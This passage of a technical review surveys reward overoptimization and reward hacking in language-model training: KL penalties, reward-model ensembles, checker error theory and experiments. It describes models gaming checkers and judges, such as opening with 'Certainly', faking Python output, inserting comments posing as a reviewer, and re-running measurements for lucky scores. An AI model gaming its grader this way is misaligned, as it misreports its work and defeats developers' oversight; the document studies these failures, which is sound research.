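A ceiling on the gain also does not imply a decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, each response's proxy score equals its expected true reward given the comparisons. The proxy is therefore calibrated, and a larger $K$ never lowers the expected true reward. The theorem shows only that the extra distance is useless, so the warning that a larger budget risks harm rests on measured curves such as those of Gao and colleagues.

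### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping loses no true reward when the reward signal is good, as long as the developer can measure true reward well enough to see that it is still rising. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates early stopping with a toy run in which the proxy reward is $1 - e^{-\theta}$, the true reward is lower by $0.15\,\theta$, and training steadily increases $\theta$. The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. A stopping rule based on noisy measurements of the true reward stops at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560. The same rule applied to the proxy stops at step 19, with a true reward of 0.547. The proxy works well here because it flattens soon after the true reward peaks. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy kept rising, so stopping only when it flattened would have been far too late.

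A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and it requires no measurement of true reward. For a pass-or-fail reward, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* shows that the optimal policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ makes no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Suppose the only passing response is an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. The optimal policy produces it 2.2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. Halving the weight can thus turn a rare exploit into the usual response, but the same arithmetic applies to a rare correct answer.

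Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimizing a proxy under a KL penalty. In it, a response that the proxy overrates by $x$ gains an extra factor proportional to $e^{x/\beta}$. For $x = 1$, this exponential is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. They conclude that weaker penalties lead to more reward hacking, which is true when the overrated responses are bad. But independent Gaussian errors cancel out of their expression and cause no loss.

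Their experiments support Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing methods by KL divergence. They compared best-of-$n$ with PPO and with GRPO, a simpler algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-$n$ came close to the largest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of it. These rewards came from the reward model used for optimization, so the comparison shows how efficiently each method raised that model's score, but not whether it made the responses worse.

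A KL penalty can reduce accuracy even when the reward is good, as Ackermann and colleagues found in experiments on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded answers that a rule matched to the known solution, and gave a second reward for correct formatting. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model the difference was small, 72.9% against 72.4%. Several recent projects have dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind.

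### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models on the same data and distrust responses that the models score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests three ways of combining the scores of five models: their mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose response A scores about 2 from every model, while response B scores 1 from four models and 7 from the fifth. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, but A scores higher under the other two rules.

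The five reward models differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. With best-of-$n$ up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in these tests, but the gold score still declined under the mean rule when labels were noisy.

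With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and a small KL penalty of weight 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a weight of 0.2, and that penalty substantially lowered the gold reward. The variance penalty works by limiting disagreement among the five models. With noisy labels, their disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean score, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. Four or five models provided most of the benefit.

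Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the gap between the optimized policy's true reward and its ideal value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on that gap. The theorem assumes that the models' errors average to zero across training runs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that real errors often don't average to zero. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that every member shared.

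Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Ensembles can also yield less true reward than plain training when the proxy is good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used three smaller reward models with a variance penalty. On a summarization task, plain training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 35.6% to 89.9%, while the ensemble reached 81.8%. On a general instruction task, plain training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the ensemble prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model, ending at 38.3%.

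Another approach updates the reward model as the policy changes. Retraining on fresh human comparisons is expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layers. After each policy update, they train those layers on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. They report win rates 5.2% to 8.0% higher on a dialogue benchmark and 6.3% higher on summarization, with little extra computation. However, the training labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it confidently overrates a type of response, the update will tend to reinforce the mistake.

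### Pessimism about rarely seen responses

A KL penalty protects only weakly against large errors on rare responses. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, raising the probability of an event from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 100,000 increased the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats. The same change raises the coverage coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses, from 1 to about 100 million. *Chi-squared regularization* penalizes $C - 1$, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

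The penalty has a direct link to reward error. If the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is $\varepsilon^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error under the new policy to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Keeping $C$ small therefore keeps the proxy honest on average, wherever its errors are. Maximizing the proxy reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C$ gives the policy

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\Big),$$

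where the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the selection rule behind InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang, Block and colleagues.

Probability now rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than 11 times as likely, whereas a KL penalty with the same numerical weight allows a factor of about 22,000. The one-in-a-million exploit stays at 11 in a million. But if the only passing response is a correct answer that the reference policy finds once in 1,000 attempts, the chi-squared penalty limits it to 1.1%, and the KL penalty lets it reach about 96%. (The two weights multiply different penalties, so a developer would not normally set them equal.)

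Soft best-of-$n$ involves a similar choice. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that when the proxy contains errors, an intermediate setting best balances reward against error for each $n$. When the proxy is accurate, ordinary best-of-$n$ is better than the more cautious soft version.

*Distributionally robust* training makes the policy do well under the worst reward function still plausible given the proxy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cap the total error across all responses to a prompt at $\delta$. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the policy's most likely response, so the policy maximizes its average proxy reward minus $\delta$ times its largest response probability. This pushes the policy to spread probability across responses even when the proxy ranks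 them correctly.

A proposed alternative to the usual robust policy minimizes the worst-case *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the same plausible reward. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and $\delta = 0.15$. The usual robust policy splits its probability evenly between the first two, while the regret-based policy gives 83% to the first and 17% to the second. If the proxy ranks responses correctly, the regret-based policy never has a lower expected true reward than the usual robust one.

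In practice, the method adds a bonus to sampled responses that score well but have low probability under the policy, and it raises $\delta$ as KL divergence grows. The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. None of the methods used a KL penalty in the training objective.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
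|---|---|---|
| Robust, regret-based | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Robust, usual form | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The usual robust objective's peak gain was 38% smaller than GRPO's, and both ensembles also did worse than GRPO. This is partly because each figure is the best point of a run, which assumes perfect early stopping for every method, so the table doesn't show whether an ensemble prevents a later decline. The 2023 ensemble experiments instead compared scores after a fixed amount of optimization. The regret-based method reached a higher peak than GRPO at a smaller KL divergence, so its advantage came from changing the policy in a better direction, not from moving it further before the score declined.

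### Changing the updates

Some methods leave the reward model alone and alter how the policy learns from it. Ono and colleagues start from the observation that an update raises a response's probability if it scores above its group's average and lowers it otherwise. A reward error does most damage when it reverses that sign. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its last layer, so they can calculate the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign:

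$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's score relative to the group average, $h_j$ is its feature vector, and $\bar h$ is the average feature vector. The method multiplies each response's contribution by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but the first lies 1 unit from the average features and the second lies 5 units away. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the multiplier is 0.6 for the first and −1 for the second, so training makes the second response less likely instead of more likely.

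The method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, it reached 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for plain training. Its final gold reward was higher than the plain run's peak, so stopping the plain run at its best point would not have closed the gap. The method added almost no computing time. Its advantage shrank as the reward model received more preference data, and in one setting it was level with plain training (66.0% and 66.9%). The gold reward collapsed with either method when the KL penalty was very weak, so the method does not replace the penalty. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, which a developer without access to the true reward cannot do.

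Gradient regularization, a gradient penalty from Ackermann and colleagues, estimates how the gradient's size would change by taking a small trial step along the gradient, recomputing the gradient there, and comparing the two. In theory, a policy on a flatter peak in the proxy reward is exposed to fewer scoring errors. On a sharp peak, nearly identical responses get very different scores, and if the true reward varies smoothly, those differences must be errors. The proof assumes that responses are continuous, but text is discrete.

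On a general instruction task, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty did not reduce accuracy when the reward was a rule-based check. In the grade-school mathematics experiments where a KL penalty lowered accuracy, the gradient penalty raised it from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger one, although models trained with it followed the required format slightly less often. Periodic resets of the reference policy did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate of three learned reward models.

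Another study found much less protection. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, published in May, planted a loophole in the prompts of a mathematics dataset. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several methods and measured true reward with the loophole removed:

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
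|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection, their own method, has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix.
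3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, weighted by their importance in the clean training.

The idea came from comparing the main direction of weight change at steps 20 and 80. In a run without reward hacking, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means no change in direction. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower. With plain training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. Projection onto one direction prevented this for 400 steps, and projection onto 5 or 10 directions prevented it for about 200.

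The method requires clean examples, and keeping fewer directions limits what the model can learn. The study tested only one loophole and did not measure how much projection impairs learning when the reward has no loophole. It also did not establish whether the direction of the updates matters, because projection discards part of every gradient and may simply slow the policy down. The peaks differ by less than 0.04, and the large differences appear only after a fixed amount of training, as they would if every run followed a similar path at a different speed. Comparing true reward at equal KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

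## Random and systematic errors in automatic checkers

A pass-or-fail checker can err only by passing a wrong response (a *false positive*) or failing a correct one (a *false negative*). If these errors occur at random, training still moves toward correct answers as long as the checker passes correct responses more often than wrong ones, a condition that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?*. If the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, it can end up passing almost every check while solving almost no problems.

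### Random errors and the direction of learning

An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the response. Let TPR be the chance that the checker passes a correct response (the true-positive rate) and FPR the chance that it passes a wrong one (the false-positive rate). Their difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, and a coin flip has $J = 0$.

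Suppose the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability $p$. Its average reward $q$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its reward are

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)} .$$

GRPO computes each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. On average, the advantages are

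$$\text{correct: } \frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma} .$$

The gap between them is $J/\sigma$. If a single logit controls the probability of a wrong answer, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes that logit by $-\eta\, p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$ on average. A small change in the logit changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

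$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so doubling it moves the policy along the same curve in half the time, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. The equation describes average behavior for small steps. Rad and colleagues note that real updates also fluctuate around this average, by an amount proportional to $\eta$ divided by the square root of the group size.

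A checker that passes 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.6$. When the policy is right half the time, $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so correct responses have an average advantage of 0.6 and wrong ones −0.6. With a perfect checker, these averages would be 1 and −1, so wrong answers become rarer at 60% of the speed they would with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues summarize the slowdown as a factor of about $1/J$, or 1.7 here, but solving their equation shows that it depends on the target error rate. Reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 1.9 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reducing them to 1% takes 3.8 times as many. With a perfect checker, $\sigma$ shrinks as failures become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. Random false negatives keep $\sigma$ from falling below 0.4, so late progress is slow. The share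 of wrong answers still goes to zero in both cases, which is why Rad and colleagues say such noise affects the speed of learning but not its outcome.

This result assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly and that there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, which keeps it close to the reference policy. A lower $J$ weakens the effect of the reward, so noise leaves more wrong answers however long training lasts.

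### Code generation with random errors

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. They did five runs at each setting, each lasting 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
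|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ correctly predicted every time whether accuracy would rise or fall, and accuracy hardly moved at $J = 0$. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, lowering $J$ further. The experiment supports the claim about direction, but the noisy runs with positive $J$ ended below the clean run, so it doesn't show that all of them would eventually reach the same accuracy.

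At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In the equation, this difference comes from $\sigma$. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning starts 2.3 times faster in the first case. This advantage should reverse once most answers are correct, because $\sigma$ then stays large only with false negatives.

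Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for noise on easier code problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. With probability $\rho$, they flipped all the test results for a prompt at once. Without noise, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems late in training. Its score was within 1 percentage point of that average at every tested noise rate up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The losses could be larger, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score of a run was about 8 points below the clean runs' best at 40% noise, and 30 points below at 50%.

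Flipping every result in a group reverses all its advantages, so if a fraction $\rho$ of groups is flipped, the average learning signal is $1 - 2\rho$ times the clean one. This factor is 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.4 at 30%, the same as $J$.

Error rates alone do not determine the learning signal. At a noise rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped together, 0.864 when each response flipped separately, and 0.854 when each test result did. Separate flips scramble the ranking within a group. Each of the two lower scores is based on only two runs, but a calculation by Plesner and colleagues also shows that the pattern of errors matters. Suppose one random draw decides whether to fail all the passing results in a group, and a second decides whether to pass all the failing ones, each with probability 20%. The group's signal is then unchanged 64% of the time, reverses 4%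 of the time, and is zero 32% of the time because every reward is the same. If a single draw flips everything with probability 20%, the signal is unchanged 80% of the time and reverses 20% of the time. Both schemes have the same error rates and the same average signal, but the first has half the variance.

These experiments redraw the noise each time a prompt comes up. Plesner and colleagues also used language models as judges, whose errors may recur. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run.

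### Delay, plateau and collapse

A *systematic* error depends on some property of the response, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for up to 500 steps on new problems at every step. Sampled as in training, the untrained models solved about 21% and 16% of the problems. A correct checker then measured how many the trained models solved:

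| Error in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
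| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped writing whatever the checker rejected and then learned arithmetic as usual, although OLMo had not fully caught up in one case. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. But a policy cannot avoid every false negative. If a checker rejects all answers in some subject, the policy gets no signal to learn that subject.

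Systematic false positives were much worse. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the models learned to open with that word and then work through the sum mostly correctly. But once every response contains the trigger, every response passes, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops at whatever accuracy the model has reached. With "python", the checker rewarded the models for writing lines that resembled a program and making up its output instead of calculating the answer. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

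This danger doesn't show up in the initial error rate. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer, and 10% of wrong answers contain the trigger. Then $J = 0.9$ at the start, which would be harmless if the errors were random. As the policy learns to include the trigger, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ approaches zero. Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

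Two properties of a trigger predicted the outcome better: how often it appeared before training, and its *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage, computed with a correct checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive when those responses tend to be better than average. Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

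| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers that tend to occur with good answers spread along with them and cause a plateau. A trigger that tends to occur with bad answers causes collapse if it is common and tends to disappear if it is rare. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

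Models also exploit a trigger only if they produce it during training and it works reliably. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training learned almost as well as it did with a correct checker. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the models did not exploit it, presumably because correct arithmetic soon earned more reward.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments used artificial errors on one simple task, and a real checker may have several flaws at once.

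### A race between correct answers and accepted errors

A checker gives correct answers and wrongly accepted ones the same reward, so they compete on other grounds. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the wrong ones gain. Let $h$ be their share of all passing responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. In the limit of small steps, $h$ grows exactly when

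$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0 .$$

Neither term contains the learning rate. The first is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second grows with $h$ because responses that are already common contribute more to the gradient.

If the policy has just one logit for each of the three groups, the first term is −1 and the second is $2h$. Accepted errors then gain on correct answers only if they already outnumber them. Solving the equations for two starting points gives:

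| Share of responses that pass | Correct, starting from 10% correct and 5% wrongly accepted | Correct, starting from 5% correct and 10% wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 70% | 57% | 13% |
| 90% | 79% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

The same checker, with the same rule for accepting errors, produces a good policy from one starting point and a bad one from the other. In the second case, true reward rises before it falls, as in the experiments with learned reward models. Since the learning rate does not affect these figures, slower training would only postpone the decline.

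Real networks can learn to exploit a checker's error even when correct answers are more common at the start. The trigger "reason step by" initially appeared in fewer responses than were correct, yet it came to dominate. One likely reason is that a network can learn to repeat a phrase more easily than it can learn decimal arithmetic.

### Errors in real tests and answer keys

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a set of beginner Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about a hundred. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using either the original or the extended tests as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each.

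The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than the other models, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 on the difference. The false positive rate did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the training length. In Zhang's audit, about half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were wrong, and the other failures were artifacts of the tests.

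These errors are systematic, because a given wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 that Zhang examined were different, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. No single habit would have passed many tests, so there was little for the policy to learn. With a larger model or longer training, the policy might still learn such a habit.

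If the answer key for a question is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. TPR is then zero and $J$ is negative for that question, however accurate the other keys are. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a mathematics model's own mistakes as wrong keys. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.5% to 9.8%. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in that work were correct.

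Training algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than plain GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong. Some of these algorithms assume that errors are independent and occur at known rates, which does not hold for an answer key. Zhu and Kang corrected human errors in 62% of a sample of 600 database-query problems, and models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

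### Which errors more training removes

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded, much as Egashira and colleagues did, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between studies that found imperfect checkers good enough, which used random flips, and studies that found noisy data destructive, which used wrong answer keys.

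The review also shows limits of the theory of random errors. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at $J = 0.4$. In another, with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, so the tolerance of errors they report may not apply to other models.

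Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can replace mild errors with dangerous ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. If its errors were random, training would still succeed, but more slowly. However, some language-model checkers accept stock phrases in place of answers. After training against one of these, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

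More training therefore tends to remove the effect of random errors when $J$ is positive, and of false negatives that the policy can avoid. It does not correct a wrong answer key, and scattered false positives like those in MBPP can persist without increasing. The policy learns to exploit false positives that share a trigger if it can produce that trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In the theory, a higher learning rate brings each of these outcomes sooner but does not change which one occurs.

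A developer cannot tell from the checker's verdicts which case applies. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The training records would be identical, so no monitor that relies on them can tell the two worlds apart. For the same reason, no correction based on those records, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

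Separate information about correctness can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones that the checker also accepts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker on every second step. Moya and colleagues instead audited some of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust each update. This reversed the decline in correctness of a language model whose reward had been rising.

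## Reward exploitation in long training runs and frontier models

Most of the experiments with planted checker errors used small models and simple tasks. In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, a model likewise exploited a weaker judge more as training went on. Finished frontier models don't show this simple pattern, since some of the most capable models of late 2026 have the lowest measured rates of cheating.

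### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model as the judge. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts that were favorable. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the true reward.

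They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. This coefficient always has the same sign as Youden's index. During training, the reward rose while the coefficient steadily fell. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In a comparison run with an exact answer checker instead of the judge, accuracy peaked at 77.3% and leveled off, so the judge's errors are more likely than the length of training to have caused the decline.

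The model learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Exploitation came sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, and also when they used only 20% of the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Supporting this, gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than gains in the checker's reward. A few exploitable problems might therefore be enough to teach the model a habit it uses everywhere.

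In another variant, the judge picked the better of two solutions. This trained the model toward the judge's preferences more efficiently, and the model exploited the judge sooner. This variant is the closest the experiments come to testing the effect of optimization speed, but it changed the reward as well as the speed.

They tested debate as a remedy. The same model also played a critic, which attacked each solution and received one minus the solver's reward. The judge then remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The higher peak closes about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the checker.

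Some of this stability may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the ordinary learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The three ordinary runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested the lower learning rate on its own. Debate also created a new way to exploit the reward. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct.

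### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a reward without having a concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing boat that spins in circles to collect points. He calls this reward hacking and distinguishes it from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave well. For example, it may decide against hard-coding test answers because it expects a grader to notice.

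Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how reward-seeking changed during a training run of OpenAI's o3. They tested several checkpoints from the run as follows:

1. Write synthetic articles and textbooks in which graders reward one coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
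2. Train one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

If the first copy uses that style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points. The swap matters because a model might adopt a style simply from reading about it often, and both copies read about both styles.

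The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. But the gap stayed near zero when two other authorities conflicted in the documents. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. In one honesty test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. One of these, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model changed far less, which is consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

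The o3 result is direct evidence that more reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. But it covers a single run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and it does not measure any loss of true reward.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain related evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior.

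*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes exploits that earlier models had not shown. In one case the model measured the same code repeatedly to get a better result, and described this as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". This is best-of-$n$ selection on pure noise, which can raise the score without improving the code.

### Spread to other tasks and behavior

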